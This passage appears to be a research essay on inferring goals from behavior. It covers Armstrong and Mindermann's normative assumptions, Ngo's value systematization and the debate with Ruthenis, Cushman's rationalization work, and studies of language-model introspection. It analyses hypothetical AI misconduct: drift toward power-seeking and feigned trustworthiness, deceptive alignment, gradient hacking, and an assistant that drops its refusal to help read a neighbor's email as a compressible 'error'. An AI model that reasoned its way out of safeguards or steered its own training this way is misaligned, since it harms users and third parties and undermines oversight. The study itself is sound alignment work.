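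An observer could watch how the number in Alice's algorithm changes from hand to hand. If it rises whenever Bob plays timidly, it looks like Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. But if Alice believes that Bob plays timidly when he has a strong hand, to lure her into betting, the number would be her estimate of her chance of losing. To rule this out, the observer has to assume something about the accuracy of Alice's beliefs. Access to the algorithm still helps a great deal, because the observer has to interpret only one number instead of her whole policy.

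In practice, most people would find out whether Alice wants money by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds hands she is certain to win, they will conclude that she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works for people, but point out that anyone who reasons this way already makes a huge number of assumptions about her.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from observed behavior. These include beliefs about which rewards are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behavior. The Boltzmann model is a normative assumption when an observer uses it to infer what someone wants, and so is the belief that a person plans the same way for every goal.

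The reward recovered from a person's behavior can depend on how rational she is assumed to be. Suppose a woman has no interest in a product, sees a manipulative advertisement, and buys it. On one account, she is rational throughout, and her reward function favors the product in situations where she has seen the advertisement. On another, she never wants the product, and the advertisement overrides her planner. Both accounts perfectly fit her complete policy, which includes what she does after every possible advertisement. Most people would prefer the second account if the advertisement was manipulative enough, and the first if it merely told her something useful. A machine that always accepted the first account could satisfy her by changing her so that she was easier to satisfy.

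People constantly judge what others want and when they are irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorems about compatible pairs apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn by observation.

Children could learn some of these assumptions from adults, who tell them that someone is sad about losing or didn't mean to break a cup. Such remarks work like the labels in supervised reward inference. But a child can use them only by taking them as sincere reports of what people want, which is already an assumption about how speakers turn their wants into words. People may also start from their own case, but then they have to assume that others are like them. So the conclusion seems right for at least some starting set of assumptions, although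 culture could add a good deal to that set. That would fit the finding that American and Indian observers explained the same behavior differently.

The intended pair is by definition the one that people would judge reasonable. An observer who wants to find it therefore needs the assumptions that people actually use, even though agreement between people doesn't prove those assumptions true. Nobody has written them down in full. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a minimal set from which a machine could infer the rest, given enough data. They prefer a small set because an observer with a detailed but mistaken model of what people want can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

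## How an agent might replace its action rules with a goal

An agent can also interpret its own behavior by looking for a goal that is simpler than its collection of action rules and would explain them. It may then start acting on that goal. If it has inferred the wrong goal, it may behave differently from then on, whereas an outside observer's mistaken inference doesn't change the agent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described such a process in a 2023 post, *Value systematization*. For example, the assistant might come to treat its rule "answer questions about the dose of a medicine with a warning" as one way to keep users well informed, and most of its other rules as ways to do the same.

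To replace its action rules with a goal, an agent has to find a value that covers its earlier ones and start caring about that value for its own sake. It could do the first without the second. Ngo gives the example of someone who strongly values honesty and then becomes a utilitarian, judging everything by how much welfare it produces. This person concludes that honesty matters only when it is useful, and starts lying whenever a lie is useful.

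Ngo defines a value as anything an agent finds desirable in itself, including ways of acting as well as outcomes. A commenter asked where honesty fits, since someone strictly committed to it wouldn't tell one lie now for a 10 percent chance of avoiding 20 later. Ngo answered that honesty is a value insofar as people care about it intrinsically. Under this definition, the simpler value that replaces the assistant's rules doesn't have to be a desired outcome. It could be one broad action rule, such as "be cautious". Ngo is mainly concerned with broad goals that would give an AI system a reason to take power, and he considers systematization the most plausible way such goals would arise.

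### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo compares how an agent systematizes its values to the history of science. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behavior as the product of traits that increased reproductive success. In each case, a simpler and broader theory incorporated the earlier beliefs. Scientists looking for such theories have to balance simplicity against fit with the data, while an agent systematizing its values balances simplicity against the tendency to keep its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

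This account relies heavily on conservatism, because only the agent's existing values can count against a value that is too simple, whereas data can refute a physical theory that is too simple. Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment writer who argued with Ngo at length in the comments, pointed out that having no values at all would be simplest.

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare. This goal covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they didn't. But utilitarians also have to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Ngo compares utilitarianism's power to that of relativity. One commenter thought it was closer to the theory that the world is an infinite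 jumble of random stuff, which is extremely simple but gets the details wrong.

Other examples require people to give up less. Someone may extend concern for friends and family to a much wider circle, or turn a childhood wish to win games into a desire for large achievements. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, which identifies five bases of moral judgment, including harm and care. He writes that many Westerners have come to treat the other four as means of preventing harm. They are much less likely than other people to condemn harmless violations, such as eating the body of someone who had consented to it.

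These different rates are observed, but the idea that people reached their views by simplifying earlier ones is Ngo's interpretation. A commenter suggested a narrower explanation, that educated Westerners may have learned to systematize from science and then applied the habit to their values, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that grounding morality in harm is most prominent among them. Another commenter doubted that many self-described utilitarians have replaced their old values, and thought that a confused verbal part of them was in conflict with the rest. Ngo notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

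### Three routes in an AI system

Ngo expects an AI system to acquire a mixture of values early in training, all closely tied to what earned it reward. Some, such as obedience and honesty, would please its users. Others, such as stockpiling resources or appearing trustworthy when it isn't, would earn reward only because users made mistakes. Its behavior would be broadly acceptable at first, since extreme misbehavior would conflict with many of these values. He worries that systematization could then weaken the good ones.

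| Earlier values | Possible simpler value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordination with other AI systems | Benevolence toward other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting |

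Ngo considers the last two helpful, so systematization isn't harmful in itself. But it is hard to predict which result will occur, and when. A system might not systematize its values until it meets an unfamiliar situation, much as a politician might not think seriously about how to use power until after winning an election.

Ngo suggests three routes. The first is gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalizing large weights. Ngo draws a parallel with grokking, in which a network that seems to have finished learning its training examples suddenly becomes much better at new ones if training continues. The usual explanation is that the network has switched to a simpler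 solution. Because the adjustments are small, gradient descent is also a source of conservatism. But Ngo warns that the amount of change in the weights is a poor measure of change in values, since a system could keep most of its goals and still come to treat some of them only as means to others.

An agent might also replace its action rules with a goal through reasoning. When it faces an unfamiliar choice, it has to think about how to trade its goals off against each other, and further training can build its conclusions into its weights. If developers reward it for accurately describing its intentions before each task, it may come to favor intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

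The system could also deliberately work out which new values would best systematize its current ones, intending for training to instill them. Ngo calls this an example of gradient hacking, in which a system deliberately influences its own training.

Researchers have observed grokking and the tendency toward simple solutions in real networks. Ngo's extension of these findings to values is a conjecture that he acknowledges is very speculative. The parallel with grokking is also imperfect, because a network that groks arithmetic gives more correct answers, while there are no correct answers against which to check a simpler value. Ngo expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks and so need simplicity more.

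### Value concretization

An agent's values can also become narrower. Ngo calls this value concretization, and his example is an AI system that wants to acquire resources and then receives further training in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns the same reward as wanting resources, so if wanting money is simpler, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, a person who starts out wanting a successful career may gradually come to care about one particular ambition.

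Ngo thinks concretization might guard against deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only to become better able to pursue some other goal. If that other goal rarely affects what the system does, it may be simpler for the system to be motivated directly by the values it has been pretending to have.

Both processes can make an agent's values simpler, so we can't predict from a pull toward simplicity alone whether those values will become broader or narrower. For example, an assistant might want users to know the right dose but only ever receive requests where a warning achieves this. It could then end up just wanting to give warnings, which would replace its outcome target with an action rule.

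### Ruthenis's alternative

Ruthenis accepts that an agent may find a simpler value W behind its values X, Y and Z, but sees no reason for it to start caring about W. An agent that wants X, Y and Z could use W to make quick decisions and check now and then that W still served them. To replace them with W, it would need a desire for systematic values strong enough to outweigh its existing values. He also doubts that gradient descent explains the human examples, since people mostly systematize their values by doing moral philosophy.

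Ruthenis once had an explanation for such a desire. A young mind has many habits, each of which serves the purpose of its training in some situations. When it becomes able to plan, it needs a goal, but it may not yet have a concept of that purpose, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genetic fitness. Training might therefore give it a drive to work out what its habits were for and to pursue that. He still finds this plausible but now prefers a simpler explanation.

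In the simpler version, an agent describes the world at several levels of detail and carries its values from one level to the next. If u(x) is the value of a detailed state x, then the value of a broader description y is

u′(y) = E[u(x) | y]

which is the average value of the detailed states that y might stand for, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a woman cares only about her friends Alice and Bob and starts thinking about national economies. She asks how well the two of them are likely to do in each economy and concludes that she should favor prosperity. A broader description has fewer variables, so her concern for Alice and her concern for Bob now both point to the same thing.

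Prosperity is still only a means for her, even though she looks as if she has systematized her values. She would oppose a policy that enriched the country but ruined both her friends. Ruthenis thinks people drift toward broad values because they forget which of their aims were means, a mistake that an ideal agent would never make. Value concretization is the same translation in reverse.

Ngo replied that a broader concept often changes the narrower ones instead of just summarizing them. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory showed them that this idea had never quite made sense. An agent that keeps its old values may likewise find that they are undefined in many cases.

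Ruthenis distinguished learning about the world from changing one's values, using the example of a woman who wants a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Learning what the rest of the machine does gives her no reason to stop wanting this. Ngo answered that if the gear repairs itself by replacing its atoms, there may be no clear line between that gear and another one. "The gear that moves the piston" may be much easier to define, so she may come to care about that instead, and then she wouldn't mind if someone swapped in a copy. In Ruthenis's view, she would only have discovered what she had valued all along.

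Ruthenis seems right that finding a simpler value gives an agent no reason to care about it. Ngo's reply is strongest where the old value has no definite meaning. That is true of some of the assistant's possible rules, but hardly of "asked about a dose, answer with a warning". Near the end of the exchange, Ngo limited his claim to agents that want simplicity, or that have an incomplete picture of the world and want well-defined preferences across many situations. He thinks most agents strongly value simplicity. He also agreed that an agent could end up with similar results by forgetting which of its aims were only means to others, but he regards that as a separate process.

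### Why a conflict between rules needs resolving

Ngo's main example of values that need repair is values that conflict with each other. He cites the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes at the cost of one life. People who follow moral rules tend to approve of diverting the trolley with a lever and disapprove of pushing someone onto the tracks, yet they also say that it makes no moral difference whether a person acts with a lever or with their hands. One commenter asked why an agent would need to resolve such a conflict, when it could do as people constantly do and go with whichever intuition feels stronger at the moment.

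Going by feel does produce a decision. As Ruthenis observed, people with strict rules may hesitate when those rules conflict, but they don't shut down. Another commenter suggested that an agent could make its rules more detailed by adding an exception each time it settled a conflict. Chess players do this when they start with fixed values for the pieces and learn from experience when those values don't hold. Someone objected that chess players can test every exception against the overriding goal of winning. The commenter replied that feeling that one result was better than another would also work as feedback.

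The commenter who raised the question also suggested why people simplify their morality anyway. People may need short statements of their values to reason about them explicitly. Simple theories may also earn philosophers status, simple values are easier to display to others, and people may carry over a taste for simplicity from science. The commenter wasn't sure how these reasons applied to AI. Explicit reasoning seems the most likely to apply, given Ngo's suggestion that systems could learn to favor intentions they can describe quickly.

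The assistant's table contains no conflicts because it gives exactly one response to each of the 64 requests. A conflict appears only when a new request fits two rules, and a tie-breaking rule such as "choose the more cautious response" would settle it. Conflicts therefore give an agent a reason to have some way of choosing between its rules, but an outcome target is only one candidate.

### People who adopt the desires they infer

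Experiments suggest that people sometimes infer a desire from something they did and then adopt it. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as the reverse of rational action. A rational agent uses its beliefs and desires to work out what to do, whereas a person who rationalizes acts first, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often comes to hold them.

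Much of what people do comes from instincts, social norms and habits, which need not involve reasons. In one of Cushman's examples, a baby crawls to a high point and pulls back from the edge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. By explaining its own movement, the baby could acquire that belief, or a desire to avoid heights, and then use it in situations that the instinct doesn't cover. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction" because the belief or desire didn't cause the movement but can still help the baby. Evolution, culture and reward have already fitted people's instincts, norms and habits to the world, so the beliefs that would justify them are often true and the desires often beneficial.

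Habits are harder to explain this way, because habits and planning both start from the same rewards. Cushman answers that they estimate value differently. In chess, habit learning strengthens the moves that led to checkmate after it happens, while planning looks ahead from the current position. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving might notice this and adopt "serve and volley" as a subgoal that she can plan around. In a commentary published with the article, Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object that when a habit works, the person usually already had the relevant belief and desire. When it misfires, as when someone switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, the person just says she forgot. Their objection matters here because the assistant's action rules, if learned from reward, resemble habits more than instincts.

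Cushman presents rationalization as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. He writes both natural selection and learning from reward as a function that turns an objective and an environment into a policy:

f(objective, environment) = policy

f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

The first line resembles p(R) = π with the environment written separately. Rationalization runs the function backward, from a sample of the person's actions to what she might want and what the world might be like. With M for the environment, and R, s and a for the reward function, situation and action as before, the probabilistic version is

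P(R, M | s, a) ∝ P(R, M | s) × P(a | s, R, M)

On the right-hand side, the first factor is the prior, and the second assumes a planner that acts rationally. That assumption is wrong for an instinct. Skalse and Abate showed how badly assuming the wrong planner can distort the inferred reward, but Cushman requires only that the reward be good to have, and a reward can be good to have even if it didn't cause the action. This leaves open whether the action identifies only one such reward.

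People also seem to assume rational planning when they interpret others. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) points out that the standard model of how people understand one another assumes that actions follow from plans, although people often act from habit, reflex or instinct. Cushman cites the paper as evidence that people attribute goal-directed reasoning to others far more often than it occurs.

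### What the experiments found

In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterward they value the chosen item more and the rejected one less. They are also more likely to choose the same item in the future, which Cushman takes as evidence that the desire itself has changed.

A choice might only reveal a preference that the first ratings missed. Tali Sharot and colleagues dealt with this in 2010 by tricking people about what they had chosen. Participants rated how happy they would be to visit various places, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers took pairs with identical ratings and falsely told each participant that they had subliminally chosen one over the other. Participants then rated the supposedly chosen places higher than before.

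The ratings went up by less than a tenth of a point. In his commentary, Tom Stafford puts the change at about 1 percent of the scale, compared with about 11 percent in Brehm's original study, and argues that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for rationalization. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer add that Sharot's participants didn't report any new belief or desire that explained the change. The study therefore supports the idea that people adopt a preference after a supposed choice, but not that they work out a reason.

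Choice-blindness experiments come closer to showing both steps. Researchers let people choose, then secretly swap the chosen option for another. Many participants don't notice and give detailed reasons for a choice they never made, and some later studies found that participants' attitudes had changed markedly when they made future choices. But Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who work on these experiments, report that some people accept the swap but later repeat their original choice, while others can't think of a reason.

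Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann describe an experiment in which participants judged a dilemma about sacrificing someone. The victim's race affected whether participants endorsed weighing consequences or following strict moral rules. They then applied the same principle to a second dilemma in which the victim's race was different. This is probably the best human evidence in the debate that a principle people adopt to justify one judgment can control later ones. It is poor evidence that such principles are useful, since this one carried a racial bias into a new case. Tierney and Uhlmann also note that in studies that follow people over time, earlier attitudes predict later behavior far better than past behavior predicts later attitudes.

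One of Cushman's examples of a useful fiction has a factual problem. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafoods, many of them toxic, and Cushman writes that most do so simply because of the norm. Dahl and Waltzer checked the interviews with the mothers and found that most believed the foods were dangerous to their babies. The women may have formed this belief by rationalizing the norm or learned it along with the norm, but the interviews don't show that they followed the norm without a reason.

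Other commentators accept that people rationalize but propose different functions for it. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that it protects reputations, citing evidence that people rationalize less when their actions are private. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks it protects people's good opinion of themselves. In a study he cites, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue that conflicting thoughts bring conflicting tendencies to act, so a person may do better by committing to one tendency, even if the belief that supports it is false. Their proposal is also a possible answer to the question about conflicting rules, because an agent that keeps wavering may act less effectively than one that settles on a slightly worse option.

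In his reply, Cushman credited the commentators with separating self-serving rationalization from the transfer of information he had proposed, and with showing that the two have different functions. He also took up their points that such transfers can happen before action and that the social benefits may be at least as important as the personal ones. Researchers have observed the small experimental changes and the invented reasons, but the idea that people evolved to rationalize because it improves their planning remains a conjecture. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle suggested testing this idea by training people to rationalize more and checking whether they plan better.

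Adopting a desire may also leave the original impulse in place. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka imagine someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly from an impulse she isn't aware of, and decides that she must be afraid of the river. The next day, the impulse and the fear together make her avoid the river more strongly than the fear alone would explain. She infers that she must be more afraid than she thought, and could eventually become terrified of it. Cushman allows that people may dismiss an action as a mistake, as someone might after jumping away from a rubber snake, but he leaves open how they decide when to do so. Adina Roskies points out that if people regularly act on the desires they have made up, later explanations that refer to those desires will often be true.

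## What changes when the agent interprets its own behavior

The proof that any reward function can explain any policy assumes that the observer is free to choose the planner. An agent looking for a goal to adopt has less freedom, because it already has a planner and will use it to pursue whichever goal it adopts. Suppose the assistant has the 40-bit routine from the earlier example, which uses the world model to pick a response that leads to a specified outcome. The assistant can specify any of the 64 outcomes, but the routine stays the same.

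### Which explanations the agent can act on

With a fixed routine, the assistant can reject the reversed-sign pair by running the pair's reward through that routine and comparing the result with its table. Under this pair, the assistant always wanted users not to be well informed and always planned for the opposite of what it wanted. If it adopted that reward, the assistant would pursue it with its ordinary routine, which doesn't reverse anything, so all 59 of the responses that used to inform people would change.

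The indifferent pair fails the same test, because the routine would reproduce the table from a reward of zero only by a fluke.

The greedy pair rewards the assistant for doing what it already does, and this reward is harder to exclude. A routine that accepts only the names of outcomes can't use it, but a more general planner can use it and will return the old table of action rules exactly. An assistant that adopted this reward would keep those rules and would not aim at any outcome.

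Whether it is realistic to assume a fixed planner depends on how the agent's goal changes. The assumption suits an agent that reasons its way to a new goal, which is one of Ngo's three routes. It is less realistic when gradient descent changes the goal or when the agent can rewrite its own planning code, because the planning can change too. Those cases are closer to the observer's, who is free to vary both the planner and the goal.

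Even with a fixed routine, the assistant still has something to interpret, because training instilled the old rules separately and they only partly agree with what the routine would do. With the best of the 64 targets, the routine reproduces 59 responses, so no outcome target forms a compatible pair with this routine alone. The assistant knows how it will plan from now on, but it still has to decide how to interpret the other five responses.

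### Five exceptions as errors or as wants

Suppose a woman who has saved carefully for years finds five large payments in her bank statements, all for presents for her sister. She could call them lapses, or she could conclude that she also wants to be generous to her sister. Both interpretations fit the statements, but the one she adopts will affect how she spends her money next year.

The assistant is in the same position with its five exceptions, which take up 40 of the 86 bits in the description of its table. They could be errors in the planner that produced its past behavior, or special wishes in the reward that override the general target. The list of exceptions is the same length either way.

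| The assistant treats the exceptions as | Description of its past | Responses it changes | Description of its future policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 86 bits | 5 | 46 bits |
| Wants | 86 bits | 0 | 86 bits |

An assistant will correct the exceptions in its behavior if it interprets them as errors, but keep them if it interprets them as part of what it wants. For example, an assistant might decline to explain how to get into a neighbor's email account. If the target is to leave the user well informed, declining is an error, because a full answer would do that. An assistant that corrects this error will start helping people read their neighbors' email.

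Another exception might be an obvious glitch, such as answering a question about the boiling point of water with another question. A sensible assistant would correct the glitch and keep the refusal. But there are 2^5 = 32 ways to sort five exceptions into errors and wants. All of them fit the old table, and each leads to a different table afterward. A mixed sorting takes at most 5 extra bits to describe, one per exception, so the simplicity prior favors treating all five alike by at most 32 to one. This small preference comes from the length of the description, not from the content of the exceptions.

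The assistant can break the tie by applying a preference for simplicity to what it will become. Dropping the exceptions saves 40 bits, which makes the simpler goal about a trillion times more probable under the prior. This gives the assistant a reason to prefer being a simpler agent, but no evidence that the refusal was ever a mistake. A conservative assistant would instead keep all five, including the glitch.

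### Discovering a goal and adopting one

If an agent mistakes its own goal and then adopts the one it inferred, that goal becomes its actual goal, whereas an outside observer's mistake remains a mistake. When the assistant corrects its five exceptions, it removes the evidence against its own interpretation. Its behavior then fits the target perfectly, and anyone who studies the new table will find a 46-bit program with no exceptions.

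There may have been no fact about the assistant's goal before that. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that describing an agent as a planner and a reward is basically an intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. Armstrong uses the stance instead to extract preferences so that a machine can satisfy them, and he doesn't regard the division into planner and reward as a natural fact about the world. On this view, the assistant had a table and some machinery that produced it, but nothing settled whether the refusal was an error, so adopting a goal is a decision. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree but wasn't sure, and he didn't think his objections depended on it.

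On the opposite view, an agent can discover what it wanted all along, as Ruthenis said of the woman who cared about a gear. A representation of "The user is well informed" inside the assistant might have steered it toward the 59 responses from the start. Researchers could test this by altering that representation and seeing which responses changed. If the 59 changed, the assistant would be right to say that it had found its target. If none did, the target would be a useful fiction in Cushman's sense, meaning a goal that fits the behavior but didn't cause it.

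The case for discovery is good for the 59 responses, but Armstrong's view looks right about the other five. The same experiment would show only that something else caused them. The refusal could be left over from a bad training example or come from a separate concern for the neighbor's privacy. Further experiments might show that the assistant declines only when the neighbor would be harmed, which would make the refusal look much more like a want. But concluding that it is a want because it depends on harm would still require a normative assumption, however natural.

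### What language models can report about themselves

An agent with access to its own workings might not have to infer its goals from its behavior. The best evidence that AI systems have some of this access comes from experiments in which language models describe preferences that researchers have given them.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

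The researchers then estimated the weights each model was actually using from 50 new choices per character. The estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices.

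| Reported weights compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense about condos can't explain the results, because the original models' figures are low. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, so the training improved more than the models' memory for particular weights. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 percent.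 The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

The experiments didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The fine-tuning that instilled the attribute weights might also have instilled a disposition to report them without introspection. The experiments also covered only choices between options with several attributes. The models were choosing as Macbeth, so an accurate report of Macbeth's taste in condos doesn't show what the models themselves want.

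*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the basic experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately, and they learned to do so later than they learned to choose. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A Gemma-4 model of similar size also reported accurately, but without the delay.

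For two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices was negative. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. It would be dangerous in an agent that adopted its reported weights as its goals, because the agent would tend to start wanting the opposite of what it had been choosing. The fixed planner rules out a reversed reward only if the agent checks the reward against its past behavior, and an agent that trusted its own reports might not check.

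Atkinson and colleagues also investigated why some models report accurately. During training, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the 32-billion-parameter model, perhaps to where its existing mechanisms for verbalizing information could use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise reported poorly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much better.

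They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same learned components. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so a score isn't enough to establish that an individual model reports accurately. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

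### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

If a model's self-knowledge comes from access to its own internals, it should explain itself better than another model trained on the same data can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models usually do explain themselves better. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. In another, they replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity with activity from a different sentence and asked the models how its output would change.

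| Exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model performed so poorly partly because it hardly ever predicted that a hint had affected its answer. A model seems to benefit a good deal from access to its own workings, but only once it has been trained to use that access.

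The advantage may come more from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains than from a model explaining itself. In a third task, describing what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on most measures. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explaining model while the model it explains stays frozen. An agent that rewrote its values as it explained them would likewise be describing an earlier version of itself.

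Other tests give conflicting results on whether models have this inside knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior were more useful for predicting that behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behavior and about each other's, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The results may differ because the tests measure different things. Knowledge of internal activity may help a model answer questions about that activity but add nothing when the training data already answers a question about behavior.

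Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard, under which introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent something about its own internal states, not just to produce outputs that depend on them. They re-examined a test in which researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and check whether the model detects the interference. In a new condition, they left the internal activity alone and simply told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported interference in this condition too. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

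Singh and colleagues consider the controls in the condo experiment strong, but note that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge, not from the model monitoring its decisions as it makes them. This distinction matters less for an agent searching for a goal than for a theory of introspection, because stored knowledge would serve the agent just as well if it were accurate and stayed up to date.

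### Why an accurate report leaves the sorting undone

A perfect report of an agent's weights still wouldn't separate its wants from its errors. Armstrong has used a simple model of anchoring to discuss this. A person hears a random number n and then names a price for an object whose value to her is V:

price = ¾V + ¼n

If chocolate is worth 20 to her and she has just heard the number 80, she offers ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 80 = 35. She could report both weights exactly, and an observer would know everything about how she sets prices but couldn't tell whether the ¼ is a bias, as most people would say, or whether she likes naming prices close to numbers she has heard. Similarly, an assistant with complete self-knowledge could list its target, its routine and its five exceptions, and would still have 32 ways to sort them.

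The condo experiment avoids this problem by assuming an answer. Plunkett and colleagues estimate the weights with logistic regression, which models choices as a weighted total plus noise. This is the "noisily optimal" planner again, which counts any attribute that consistently affects the choices as a preference and only the random part as error. When a model trained to prefer small condos kept some of its earlier preference for large ones, the researchers could call that a deviation because they had chosen the intended weights themselves. They trained the models to report those intended weights, not the slightly different ones the models were using. The assistant has no such record of what its rules were supposed to be.

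Armstrong suggested looking at where the random number enters the person's thinking. If it affects her estimate of how much she needs the chocolate, the effect is probably an error, since a random number has no bearing on need. If it affects her emotional response, the case for a real preference is stronger. The approach is sensible, but it depends on identifying which part of her thinking is the estimate of need, and the inner structure of her thinking may allow more than one answer.

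Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how bad that ambiguity can be in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms as explanations of how it worked. Both matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states, and each matched in several places. Larger networks may be less ambiguous, but complete access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single account of what it is doing.

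An agent's expectations about itself could provide another clue. Suppose the person in Armstrong's model predicts that she will offer 20 for the chocolate tomorrow, ignoring the effect of the random number. Her prediction is wrong, but it is some evidence that the number's influence isn't part of what she values. The evidence is stronger if she knows about the effect and tries to avoid hearing the number. Similarly, an assistant would have grounds for calling its usual response to the question about boiling water an error if it predicted that it would simply answer, or if it tried to prevent that usual response. If it also expected to keep declining the email request and did nothing to stop itself, it would have some grounds for keeping the refusal.

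Armstrong and Mindermann had warned against simply accepting people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments can change and people have blind spots about their biases. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it gives him what he really wants, though the experience stays the same. The commenter wondered whether some drives might be neither values nor biases until someone decides which they are. Armstrong replied that he thought the matter was indeterminate in principle, but that people could still make some good judgments in practice.

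## When an outcome target is a shorter description than the rules

A list of action rules gets longer with every kind of situation it covers, but the name of an outcome stays the same length. An agent that prefers short descriptions of itself therefore has some reason to replace its rules with an outcome target once the list is long enough.

In the example of the assistant, each rule takes 2 bits, so rules for n kinds of request take 2n bits. A target takes 6 bits for the name of the outcome and 40 for a routine that chooses responses leading to it. The target is shorter when

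2n > 6 + 40

or when there are more than 23 kinds of request. If the assistant already has the routine because it plans for other purposes, it only has to add the name, and the target is shorter beyond 3 requests.

These figures assume that the target reproduces every rule. The assistant's best target misses five of its 64 responses, and each exception takes 8 bits. With e exceptions and a new routine, the saving over the 128-bit table is

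128 − 46 − 8e = 82 − 8e

bits, so the target is shorter with up to 10 exceptions. With an existing routine, it is shorter with up to 15. A table of random responses wouldn't come close. If one response in four leads to the target, about 16 of the 64 would fit by chance and the other 48 would be exceptions. Compression therefore favors an outcome target only when the rules already largely serve that outcome.

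### What it costs to keep an exception

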